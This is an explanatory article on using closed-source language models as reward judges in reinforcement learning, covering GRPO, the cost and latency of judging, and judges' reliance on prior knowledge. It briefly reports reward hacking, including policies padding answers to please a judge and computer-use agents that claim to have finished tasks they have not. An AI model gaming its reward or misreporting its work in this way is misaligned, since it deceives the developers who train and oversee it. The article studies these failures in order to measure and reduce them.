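# Closed-source language models as reward judges in reinforcement learning: cost, latency and the effect of the judge's prior knowledge

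## How a language model comes to set the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model produces an output, the output receives a score (the reward), and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as solving mathematics problems or giving advice. The model in training is usually called the policy, and each output it produces for scoring is a rollout. A rollout can be one short answer or a long series of actions, such as a software agent's searches and clicks.

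A few lines of code can score the answer to a sum. No such code exists for an essay or a piece of medical advice, so developers often show the rollout to a second language model, called the judge, and turn its verdict into the reward. Some judges are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) and run it on their own machines. Others are closed-source commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, which customers can use only by sending text to the provider's interface and paying for the reply.

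### One training step

Many of these training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In outline, the training program draws a batch of prompts at each step, and the policy generates several rollouts for each prompt, choosing words with some randomness so that the rollouts differ. Each rollout gets a reward. The program compares the rewards within each prompt's group of rollouts and adjusts the policy's weights to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less. The next step repeats the process with new prompts and the slightly changed policy.

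Reinforcement learning can require millions of rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model, R1-Zero, that was trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 outputs per question, which made 512 outputs to score per step and more than five million over the whole run.

The comparison within a group has a short formula. If the $G$ rollouts for one prompt earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

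$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Subtracting the mean compares each rollout with the rest of its group, so only rollouts with above-average rewards are reinforced. Dividing by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a reward from that average) puts all groups on one scale. As a result, a prompt on which the rewards differ very slightly can change the policy about as much as one on which they differ a lot. Some variants omit the division. For example, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, only subtract the mean.

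The update then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability that the new policy gives to rollout $i$, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. The clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from a fixed reference copy of the model. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its standard of comparison from a second network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO's group average does away with that network, which saves a good deal of memory.

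The update depends on how the judge ranks rollouts for the same prompt and how far apart it scores them. A judge that scores every rollout slightly too high by the same amount does no harm, because subtracting the group's mean reward removes the excess. If it gives every rollout in a group the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Mao and colleagues note that with rewards of 0 and 1, a response has a positive advantage if and only if it is correct. This holds only if the rewards are right. When a judge passes a wrong answer in a group where other answers failed, the update makes the wrong answer more likely.

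### Four sources of reward

The formula works the same way wherever the rewards come from. In practice, they come from four main sources, and DeepSeek-R1's training used at least two.

A rule-based checker is ordinary code. For mathematics problems, DeepSeek required the policy to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler could run the code against test cases. DeepSeek kept neural networks out of the reward for reasoning tasks because it had observed that, in large training runs, they are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at the task the reward should measure.

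Checkers are unavailable for tasks where good answers can take many forms. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to write long articles and could not use rules because there is no single correct article to compare with. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) at the financial-software company Intuit wanted a model that gives businesses advice. They had records of what businesses had done, but those decisions were not necessarily good, and free-form labels from experts cost too much to collect at scale.

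One solution is to train a reward model on preferences. This network learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better, and then gives any new answer a single score. DeepSeek built one for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs. It had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than humans, judge each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. It then averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs with a clear difference. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

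A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that follows a set of instructions, without additional training for the role. Much of its appeal is that a developer can apply it to a new task by rewriting the instructions.

A reward classifier, by contrast, is a small model trained for one kind of judgement, and it returns a label or a score. DeepSeek's safety reward model works this way, whatever its size. It learned from 106,000 responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and it scores each response on its own rather than against another. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters (weights) to decide whether a software agent really completed its task. Training changes under 1% of the parameters, and a full pass for one collection of agent runs, including the statistical certification, takes one to three hours of GPU time. The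 paper uses this model to evaluate agents, not to train them, but a reward classifier would look much the same.

These categories overlap. DeepSeek's preference model learned from the verdicts of a prompted judge, and the 4-billion-parameter judge also reads a prompt. Cost and control depend on whether the model has been trained for this particular judgement and on who holds its weights.

### What the judge sees, and how a verdict becomes a number

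The simplest case is a question with a known answer. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, trained a model on a set of passages and then used GRPO to make it better at answering questions about them from memory, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. They used a short prompt instructing the judge to grade a student's answer using only the gold answer (the reference answer) supplied, without outside knowledge. The student's answer can include extra detail as long as it fully conveys the gold answer and does not contradict it. The judge must ignore style and reply only yes or no. The question, the gold answer and the student's answer follow these instructions. A yes gives a reward of 1 and a no gives 0.

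GPT-4.1 is instructed not to use outside knowledge, but nothing in the set-up prevents what it learned in training from affecting its verdict.

A reference-free judge is given the question and the candidate answer but no reference answer, so it must rely mainly on its prior knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) includes a judge of this kind, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which grades answers to trivia questions. The reward there is 1 for an answer the judge accepts, 0 for one it rejects, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the chance of acceptance is above one half.

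Other judges get a source document or a list of criteria, known as a rubric. Ben Shoham and colleagues used both. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each piece of advice on eleven yes/no criteria, one of which required every stated fact to come from the business's own financial records. Advice that would seriously harm the business failed another criterion and got a quality score of zero. Otherwise, the score was the share of the other ten criteria that the advice met. They subtracted up to 0.2 from this score for overlong reasoning and gave a flat −0.5 to output that a program could not parse. They added the length penalty because, in early runs, the reasoning grew without limit until the output format broke down.

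Lei and colleagues gave their judge, Alibaba's commercial model Qwen-Plus, a text to compare with the policy's article. This text served as a rival rather than a reference answer, and the policy's article earned 1 for beating it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Once the policy won, a stronger rival replaced it. Because judges tend to favour whichever text comes first, the researchers always put the policy's article second. This made winning harder and halved the cost of judging, since they did not have to run each comparison in both orders.

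A judge can also give a rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) takes a score from 1 to 5 from the open-weight judge GPT-OSS-120B and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, as $(\text{score} - 1)/4$. Whole-number ratings are coarse, though, and several rollouts in a group will often tie. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, get round this by reading the probabilities that the judge assigned to each possible digit and computing the expected rating,

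$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p(k)$$

If a judge assigns a probability of 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 3, the written rating is 4 but the expected rating is 3.6. The spread of the probabilities also shows how confident the judge was, and when Liu and colleagues combined two judges, they gave the more confident one more weight. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, a small judge answers SUCCESS or FAIL, and the score likewise comes from the probabilities of those two words. In one set-up for large commercial models, the model is instead prompted to reason step by step and then write out its score as a whole number from 0 to 100.

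The choice of judge can affect the result of training even when the rubric is fixed. Liu and colleagues trained the same small open-weight model on medical questions five times, changing only the judge. Two of the five judges were closed-source, GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The gap between the best and worst judges was therefore about as large as the gain from training with the worst judge. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so these scores themselves depend on a judge's opinion. But scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with an answer key, showed a similar spread, from 0.345 to 0.406.

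In the same experiments, the model learned to write the long answers that its judge rewarded. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as judge, 97% of its answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. The trained model scored worse than the untrained one on a version of the medical test that cut answers off at that limit. It scored better than the untrained one when it could finish its answers, so the added length was not all padding.

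Ben Shoham and colleagues checked for the same danger by comparing the judge's scores with past business records. Training raised their policy's score from 8.46 to 9.51 criteria out of ten, above the 8.98 scored by Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the judge. They then used the records to estimate whether the kinds of action each model recommended had been associated with higher gross profit. The trained policy ranked first on this estimate too, which is evidence of real improvement. But the untrained model ranked last on the judge's score and second on the estimate, so the two measures are only loosely related.

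### What closed access changes

Providers of closed-source judges charge for every token (word fragment) the model reads or writes, and they cap each customer's traffic. Both constraints matter when the judge must evaluate every rollout. Lei and colleagues chose Qwen-Plus partly because it was cheaper than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and started replying sooner. They also chose it because GPT and Claude models grade many of the benchmarks in their field, and the results would have been hard to trust if the same models had both trained the policy and graded it.

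Liu and colleagues could read output probabilities from GPT-4o-mini, but Gemini's interface did not provide them, so with Gemini they used whole-number ratings instead. Newer models can be more restrictive than older ones from the same provider. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support output probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, the available settings differ by model. Anthropic offers an interface, mainly for testing, that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, this interface ignores requests for output probabilities and for a fixed random seed, and most unsupported settings cause no error. A developer who sets a seed to make verdicts repeatable could therefore easily believe that it worked.

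A developer using a closed-source judge cannot use methods that require access to its weights. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses the judge's gradients to find which words of the rollout contributed most to its verdict, and divides the reward accordingly. Only someone with the weights can compute those gradients, and the judge in the paper was a frozen copy of the policy's own starting model. Whether a developer can retrain a closed-source judge depends on what the provider sells. OpenAI has offered paid fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) for some of its models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, but keeps the weights. A developer who holds the weights can retrain the judge whenever the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older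 data, because a reward model that was adequate at the start may not be adequate as the policy changes. If the provider of a closed-source judge sells no fine-tuning for it, a developer who finds a systematic error can only rewrite the prompt or switch to another model.

The provider also decides how long a model stays available. OpenAI publishes dated versions, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which a developer can specify to keep the judge constant during a run. But it also deprecates models, and it set 10 August 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5.2-chat-latest. After a shutdown, nobody outside the company can repeat a training run with the same judge or prompt it to explain a rollout's score.

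## What a paid judge costs, and how long training waits for it

A closed-source judge makes training more expensive because the provider charges for every verdict and the GPUs that train the policy can stand idle until the verdicts arrive. A developer can work out the provider's bill in advance, but the waiting time is harder to predict because it depends on how the developer schedules the work. A developer who hosts the judge pays no provider but still has to wait for verdicts.

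### The bill for one run

The provider's bill for a training run is

$$\text{cost} = S \times Q \times G \times k \times (t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $S$ is the number of training steps, $Q$ the number of prompts per step, $G$ the number of rollouts per prompt and $k$ the number of judge calls per rollout. Each call reads $t_{\text{in}}$ tokens and writes $t_{\text{out}}$ tokens, at prices per token of $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$.

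A small run of 120 steps, with 32 questions per step and 8 answers per question, needs 120 × 32 × 8 = 30,720 verdicts if the judge reads each answer once. R1-Zero's run, with five million outputs, was about 170 times as large.

The number of judge calls per rollout depends on the scoring method. Scoring each answer on its own takes one call per answer, while comparing every pair in a group of 8 answers takes 28 calls, or 3.5 per answer. Running each comparison in both orders doubles the number of calls, which Lei and colleagues avoided by fixing the order. With agents, the number can also grow with the length of the rollout, since some methods call the judge after every action.

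Output tokens usually cost much more than input tokens. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's price for GPT-5-mini as \$0.25 per million input tokens and \$2.00 per million output tokens. If the judge in the small run reads 500 tokens per verdict, enough for brief instructions, a question and a short answer, and replies with 5 tokens, the whole run costs about \$4. If it also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the run costs about \$66. Either way, a developer who grades short answers with a cheap judge has little reason to worry about the bill.

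Cost and waiting time change with long rollouts and stronger judges. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents, which operate websites, phones and desktop programs by clicking and typing. The judge reads the task, the agent's written reasoning and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots, then decides whether the agent completed the task. The benchmark has 1,019 agent runs. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

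The table gives the list price of judging all 1,019 runs once with five closed-source models, and what 30,720 verdicts would cost at the same rate. The last three columns cover a subset of 284 hard runs.

| Judge | Cost of 1,019 verdicts | Cost of 30,720 verdicts | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Failed hard runs accepted | Successful hard runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | \$86.04 | \$2,600 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
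| GPT-5.5 | \$45.44 | \$1,370 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | \$6.20 | \$187 | 85.2% | 58.1% | 37.6% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | \$2.17 | \$65 | 86.1% | 56.3% | 53.5% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | \$2.02 | \$61 | 87.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% | 14.0% |

A verdict costs about 8 cents from Claude Opus 4.8 and between 4 and 5 cents from GPT-5.5. Sun and colleagues also give a rounder figure of about \$100 for Opus, which would bring the small run to \$3,000. These are mid-2026 prices, so anyone planning a run would need to recalculate with current ones. At the same rates, a run the size of R1-Zero's would cost about \$450,000 with Opus and \$10,600 with Gemini 3 Flash.

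Even the most expensive of these judges costs much less than human labelling. People spent roughly 800 hours labelling the benchmark, or 47 minutes per run. Labelling 30,720 runs at that pace would take 24,000 hours.

### What the more expensive verdicts buy

Opus costs more than 40 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash and is less than three percentage points more accurate across all 1,019 runs. On the hard runs, it is almost 13 points more accurate. Human annotators had disagreed about most of the hard runs. Many of the hard runs are failures that look like successes, for instance because the agent says at the end that it has finished a task when it has not.

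About 70% of the hard runs are failures, so a judge that rejected every run would score about 70% on accuracy, level with Opus. Sun and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it catches. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Opus scores 69.7%, GPT-5.5 67.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 65.2%, a spread of only 4.5 points.

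The judges differ more in the kind of mistake they make. Opus misjudges about 30% of both the hard successes and the hard failures. Gemini 3 Flash rarely rejects a success, but it accepts more than half of the failures. This is worrying in training because the policy gets rewarded for claiming to have finished. Paying more for Opus mainly reduces false positives on runs that look finished. How much that matters depends on how often the policy produces such runs, so a score on a fixed set of runs is not enough to determine it.

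A more expensive judge is also not reliably more accurate. At market rates, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 cost ten times as much to run as Gemini 3 Flash but was slightly less accurate on both the full set and the hard runs.

Paying more for the same judge improves accuracy only slightly. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting, its accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.4%. A majority vote among three top judges cost several times as much as the best single judge and was only about one percentage point more accurate, because strong judges tend to misjudge the same runs.

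A developer could also save by sending the judge fewer screenshots while keeping the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Showing the judge three screenshots instead of five changed average accuracy by less than half a point, but removing the text lowered it by 7.2 points. Changes to the screenshots did flip 5–7% of individual verdicts. However, running the same judge twice on the same input, with some randomness in the judge's wording, flips 6–9% anyway.

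### How long training waits

GRPO cannot compute any advantage in a group until it has the rewards for the whole group, and the usual training program waits for every group before it updates the policy. Suppose a step needs $N$ verdicts, each verdict takes $L$ seconds, the developer sends $c$ requests at a time and the provider allows $R$ requests per second. The wait is then roughly

$$T \approx \max\left(\frac{N L}{c},\ \frac{N}{R}\right)$$

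and it can never be shorter than the slowest single reply.

The small run needs 256 verdicts per step. If a verdict takes 10 seconds and the program requests them one after another, each step waits 43 minutes and the whole run waits 85 hours. With 64 requests at a time, the wait drops to 40 seconds per step, or 80 minutes in all. But if the provider allows only 200 requests per minute, each step waits at least 77 seconds and the whole run about two and a half hours, however many requests the program sends at once.

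The cap slows training much more when the judge compares answers in pairs. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on batches of 256 prompts with 4 answers each. Four answers make 6 pairs, so each batch contains 1,536 comparisons. Their judge, DeepSeek-R1, is an open-weight model, but they reached it through a remote interface capped at 200 requests per minute, so it caused the same kind of delay as a closed-source judge. At that rate, judging every pair in a batch would take nearly eight minutes. Over the run's 76 batches, the cap alone would have added almost ten hours, during which much of an eight-GPU machine might have been idle.

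Because rollouts differ in length and finish at different times, the program can shorten the wait by sending each one to the judge as soon as it is complete, while the policy is still writing the others. Ideally, training then waits only for the verdicts on the last rollouts. This works less well when the judge compares rollouts with each other, because a comparison cannot start until both are ready. Rollouts also have to queue if the policy produces them faster than a cap on requests allows.

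A developer can also pick a cheaper and faster judge, as Lei and colleagues did with Qwen-Plus. Although its agreement with human judges was only 0.75, training with it raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's average score on three writing benchmarks from 82.2 to 84.5, slightly above Qwen-Plus's own score of 83.3. Other language models graded those benchmarks, so people might not prefer the articles. But the result does suggest that a judge need not be the best available, or even a better writer than the policy becomes.

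### Sending only the uncertain cases to a strong judge

Xu and colleagues avoided most of the ten-hour wait by using two judges. They ran a small reward model on their own machines to judge every pair of answers, and sent DeepSeek-R1 only the pairs on which the small model's judgment was uncertain.

The small model started as Llama 3.1 8B and learned from 6,766 pairs of answers that people had compared. For any two answers it outputs a number $p$, its estimate of how much better the first is than the second, and an uncertainty

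$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers the model computes to represent the pair, $\Sigma$ is a matrix calculated from the training data, and $\lambda$ sets the scale. $u$ stays near 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and grows for pairs that do not.

This differs from asking whether the comparison is close. Two answers may be about equally good, in which case people would disagree about them too and a stronger judge has little to add. An unfamiliar pair is another matter. The small model may be wrong about it because it has never seen anything similar, and a stronger model may know better. Xu and colleagues therefore route on unfamiliarity, with a threshold $\bar u$:

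$$\tilde p(y_i, y_j) = \begin{cases} p(y_i, y_j) & \text{if } u(y_i, y_j) \le \bar u \\ J(y_i, y_j) & \text{if } u(y_i, y_j) > \bar u \end{cases}$$

The strong judge's verdict $J$ is 2 if it prefers the first answer, −2 if it prefers the second and 0 for a tie. The advantage of an answer is its average margin over the other answers to the same prompt,

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \tilde p(y_i, y_j)$$

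where $K$ is the number of answers, four in their experiment. Verdicts from both judges can thus enter the same advantage.

They first tested the method on fixed sets of answer pairs with known winners. On RewardBench, the small model alone picked the better answer 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 92.3%. Sending R1 the most uncertain 24% of pairs raised accuracy to 90.6%, and sending it 42% raised it to 91.6%. On RM-Bench, where differences in style are meant to mislead the judge, the small model scored 68.0% and R1 88.1%. Sending R1 the most uncertain 44% of pairs raised the score to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when they chose the same number of pairs at random.

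The uncertain pairs also took R1 longer to judge. On RewardBench, judging with 24% of pairs routed by uncertainty took 540 seconds, compared with 361 seconds for the same number of random pairs. Routing by uncertainty was still the better use of time, with an accuracy of 90.6%. Random routing covered 42% of the pairs in 541 seconds but reached only 89.1%. If longer replies mean more tokens, a developer who sends 20% of cases to a paid judge this way can expect to pay somewhat more than 20% of the full price.

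In training, three thresholds sent about 6%, 9% and 18% of the pairs to R1, or 92, 138 and 276 requests per batch instead of 1,536. At 200 requests per minute, this cuts the minimum wait per batch from nearly eight minutes to about 30 to 90 seconds. The program also sent requests without waiting for each reply, so only part of the remaining wait delayed training.

The benefit to the trained policy was small. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. The untrained model won 24.5% of the time, and training with the small reward model alone raised this to 28.1%. When uncertain pairs went to R1, the policies won 28.9%, 28.9% and 29.8%, in order of how often they used R1. When random pairs went to R1 instead, they won 26.5%, 27.7% and 28.5%. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so the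 gain over the small reward model alone could be chance, although a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, showed a similar small gain. No run sent every pair to R1, so it is hard to say how much improvement was lost for the sake of speed.

The method doesn't require access to the strong judge's weights or probabilities, so it should work equally well with a closed-source judge. Its weakness is that the strong judge doesn't check pairs the small model classes as familiar, even when the small model is wrong about them. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to keep the number of requests within the provider's cap. That would prevent delays, but the strong judge would then check a smaller share of the uncertain pairs just when there are most of them.

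### Hosting the judge

A developer who runs an open-weight judge avoids the provider's prices and caps, but the judge still needs hardware, and training may still have to wait for the judge. Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*.

They trained models to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia over up to ten rounds. The reward came from a rule that checked whether the final answer exactly matched the known one. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, assessed whether each round's search had found something new and useful and whether the agent's reasoning was sound. In successful rollouts, the training program concentrated the advantage on the rounds that passed both tests.

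Ordinary GRPO took 8.8 hours on four GPUs. With the judge, training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of which ran the judge. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 33% increase in time. In GPU-hours, which is what a developer pays for, the increase is from 35.2 to 58.5, or 66%. The judge's own GPU accounts for half of the 23 extra GPU-hours. The other half comes from the four training GPUs, which were each busy or waiting for another 2.9 hours. A slow paid judge would also add time on the training GPUs, and the provider's bill would not include it.

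At an assumed rental price of \$3 per GPU-hour, the judge added about \$70 to the run. Opus cost far more, at \$2,600 for 30,720 verdicts, but it was reading computer-use runs with screenshots, which is much more work than judging a round of text search. Adding the judge raised the accuracy of the larger of the two policies (8 billion parameters) from 29.9% to 31.4% on a set of hard questions. The judge was probably reliable at this task, since it agreed with a human annotator on about 96% of 97 search rounds, although the researchers had refined its instructions on those same rounds.

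Wan and colleagues reduced the waiting by splitting the judge's work into parts. Their judge for computer-use agents is a single 9-billion-parameter model with four roles. After each action, one role compares the screenshots from before and after and briefly notes what changed, while another identifies the button or field that the agent clicked. Neither job depends on what the agent does next, so the judge can start on both while the computer carries out the next action, when the policy's GPUs would otherwise be idle. Only the final scoring has to wait for the end of the run. The third role reads the accumulated notes and gives the scores, but if the notes leave a doubt, it first has the fourth role inspect a particular screenshot.

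They trained the same policy with and without this overlap. Without it, each round of interaction took 58.5 seconds, including 18.3 seconds of overhead, mostly spent waiting for the judge. The overlap cut the overhead to 7.9 seconds and the total to 48.8 seconds. Overhead fell most in web-browsing tasks, from 24.1 to 8.1 seconds. Although the overlap removed more than half of the overhead, it shortened each round by only 17%, because the agent and the computer it operates account for most of the time.

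Across six combinations of policy and application, policies trained with this judge's reward completed 3.3 percentage points more of the test tasks than policies trained with the tasks' own rule-based checks (standard error 1.15 points). The same checks also measured success on the test tasks, which should have favoured the policies trained with them.

A developer could shorten the wait for a closed-source judge by overlapping it with the rollouts in the same way, but would have to pay for the extra calls. At two calls per action, a run of 20 actions needs 40 calls before the judge starts on its verdict. Wan and colleagues could afford this because a model of this size costs, by their estimate, \$0.04 per million input tokens and \$0.20 per million output tokens to run. Their judge also reuses its earlier work when successive requests begin with the same text, so they count that text only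 once.

### Verdicts of a single token

Much of a judge's delay comes from writing its reply. A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it normally generates its reply one token at a time, with a pass through the network for each. A judge that reasons for 1,000 tokens before its verdict therefore needs about 1,000 passes, while one that immediately answers yes or no needs only one.

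Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this to score solutions to mathematics problems. They show the judge the policy's full working and tell it to answer only "Yes" or "No". The program does not use the written answer. It reads the probabilities that the judge gives to the two words and computes

$$u = \frac{\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})}{\tau}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

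The reward is $r$, or zero if $r$ falls below a chosen threshold. With $\tau = 1$, a judge that assigns 80% probability to "Yes" and 20% to "No" produces a reward of 0.8. A smaller $\tau$ pushes the reward towards 0 or 1. With $\tau = 0.5$, for example, the same probabilities produce a reward of 0.94.

The quick verdicts scored higher than slower ones in a test before training. On a scale where the answer key scores 100, the open-weight judge Qwen3-8B scored 88.0 on GSM8K and 93.0 on SVAMP, two sets of school mathematics problems, when it gave quick verdicts. When it wrote out a rating with a reference solution to consult, it scored 86.5 and 87.5. Shen and colleagues also report that, with a strong judge, training on this reward alone works about as well as training on rewards from known answers.

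School mathematics may be a favourable case, because the working is already on the page and the judge only has to follow it. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, was right 78.9% of the time on the hardest part of RM-Bench, compared with 44.9% for their small reward model, which gives its score in a single pass. R1 is also far larger, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the reasoning.

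The method requires the judge's probabilities, which many closed-source models do not return. A developer can still tell such a judge to reply with one word, as Tang and colleagues did with GPT-4.1, but this gives up the graded score. A one-word answer saves very little if the model always reasons before it replies, because the reasoning uses most of the time and tokens.

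## Judging the text and judging from memory

A judge can base its verdict on the text in its prompt or on what it learned in training. Usually both lead to the same verdict. But when the prompt contradicts what the judge learned, the reward depends on which one the judge relies on.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, deliberately created conflicts between the reference answer and the judge's prior knowledge. For one question, which asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced the reference answer, the tiger Shere Khan, with the name Bing Russell. They then had GPT-4o grade an answer that also named Bing Russell. GPT-4o rejected the answer even though it matched the reference, with the explanation that "the correct answer should be Shere Khan".

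### A test for dependence on prior knowledge

A verdict depends on prior knowledge if a change in the judge's beliefs would change it while everything in the prompt stayed the same. The prompt includes the question, the answer to be graded and the grading standard, which may be a reference answer, a source document or a rubric. If $x$ stands for the whole prompt and $J(x; b)$ for the verdict of a judge with beliefs $b$, the verdict depends on prior knowledge when

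$$J(x; b) \neq J(x; b')$$

for some other set of beliefs $b'$. GPT-4o's verdict on Bing Russell fits this definition, since a judge that had never heard of *The Jungle Book* would have had no reason to reject the answer.

Experimenters cannot edit a closed-source judge's prior knowledge, but they can change its prompt. Lee and colleagues changed the reference and the answer together, so that the two still matched each other but contradicted the judge's prior knowledge. A judge that only compares the two should accept the answer both before and after the change. The experiment needs many questions because some of a judge's verdicts change even when it is run twice on the same input.

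Even judging the text takes some knowledge. A judge has to know that "UK" and "United Kingdom" name the same country to tell whether an answer matches. The distortion arises when the judge decides whether an answer matches by whether it believes the answer is true.

Judges also have biases that have little to do with truth. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured long answers, neatly formatted answers, answers without expressions of doubt, and answers they had written themselves. Each bias needs its own test. An experimenter could test for length bias, for example, by padding an answer without adding any claims. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) controlled for a preference for whichever answer comes first by having GPT-4.1 compare each pair in both orders and counting a win only if it preferred the same answer both times. Self-preference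 is harder to separate from the effect of prior knowledge, because a judge's own answers tend to reflect that knowledge. An experimenter could have another model reword the judge's answers without changing their claims, then check whether the judge still prefers them.

A judge can also give the answer too little attention. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the conversation and the rubric fixed and swapped a response that satisfied the rubric for one that violated it. The judge, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs. Ambiguous rubrics and badly constructed responses may explain some of the failures. The experiment did not test the judge's beliefs, but a judge can get a verdict wrong without any conflict between the prompt and its memory.

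### When a judge needs its own knowledge

Prior knowledge helps a judge decide whether an answer is true when there is no reference to consult, because the judge has little else to use. It can do harm when the task is to decide whether an answer agrees with a reference or whether a source supports it, since that verdict should not depend on the judge's prior knowledge.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses two judge prompts, one for each kind of task. With the first, the judge rates an answer's truthfulness from 1 to 5. With the second, the judge is given a reference answer and rates how consistent the answer is with it on the same scale. If the reference is wrong, the same answer can deserve a 5 under the first prompt and a 1 under the second.

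In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), the judge splits a response into single factual claims and checks each one against an image, a text or its own knowledge, depending on the experiment. It can answer "unknown" when the source doesn't settle the claim. When the source is a text, the judge must cite the passage that supports the claim. This citation would be especially useful with a closed-source judge, because ordinary code can check that the passage occurs in the text.

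Ma and colleagues, at Tencent, trained a reward model to answer both questions in turn. They call a sentence faithful if it agrees with the documents supplied, and correct if it is true. Their data, from a commercial search engine, consisted of questions, documents and 8,648 answers. Human annotators labelled each sentence in the answers as faithful or not, and then a different annotator, who could search the web, labelled it as correct or not. The two labels give four combinations, and the examples in the table are theirs.

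| Sentence in the answer | Faithful? | Correct? | Verdict on support | Verdict on truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodka can contain up to 96% alcohol | Yes | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| A seller who fails to deliver must by law pay three to ten times the price | Yes | No | Accept | Reject |
| 100 grams of ham sausage contain about 212 kcal | No | Yes | Reject | Accept |
| Sketching a cube teaches students to combine square and round forms | No | No | Reject | Reject |

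The seller's penalty example shows how the reward model works. The document states that China's E-Commerce Law requires compensation of three to ten times the payment, and the answer repeats this. The model first compares the sentence with the document and gives it a faithfulness score of 1. It then writes, from its own knowledge, that the law sets no such ratio, so it gives the sentence a correctness score of 0. The human annotator agreed, noting that compensation should follow the contract or the actual loss.

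A judge asked only to check whether the text supported that sentence should have accepted it. Rejecting it because of prior knowledge of the law would have been an error for that task, even though the claim is false.

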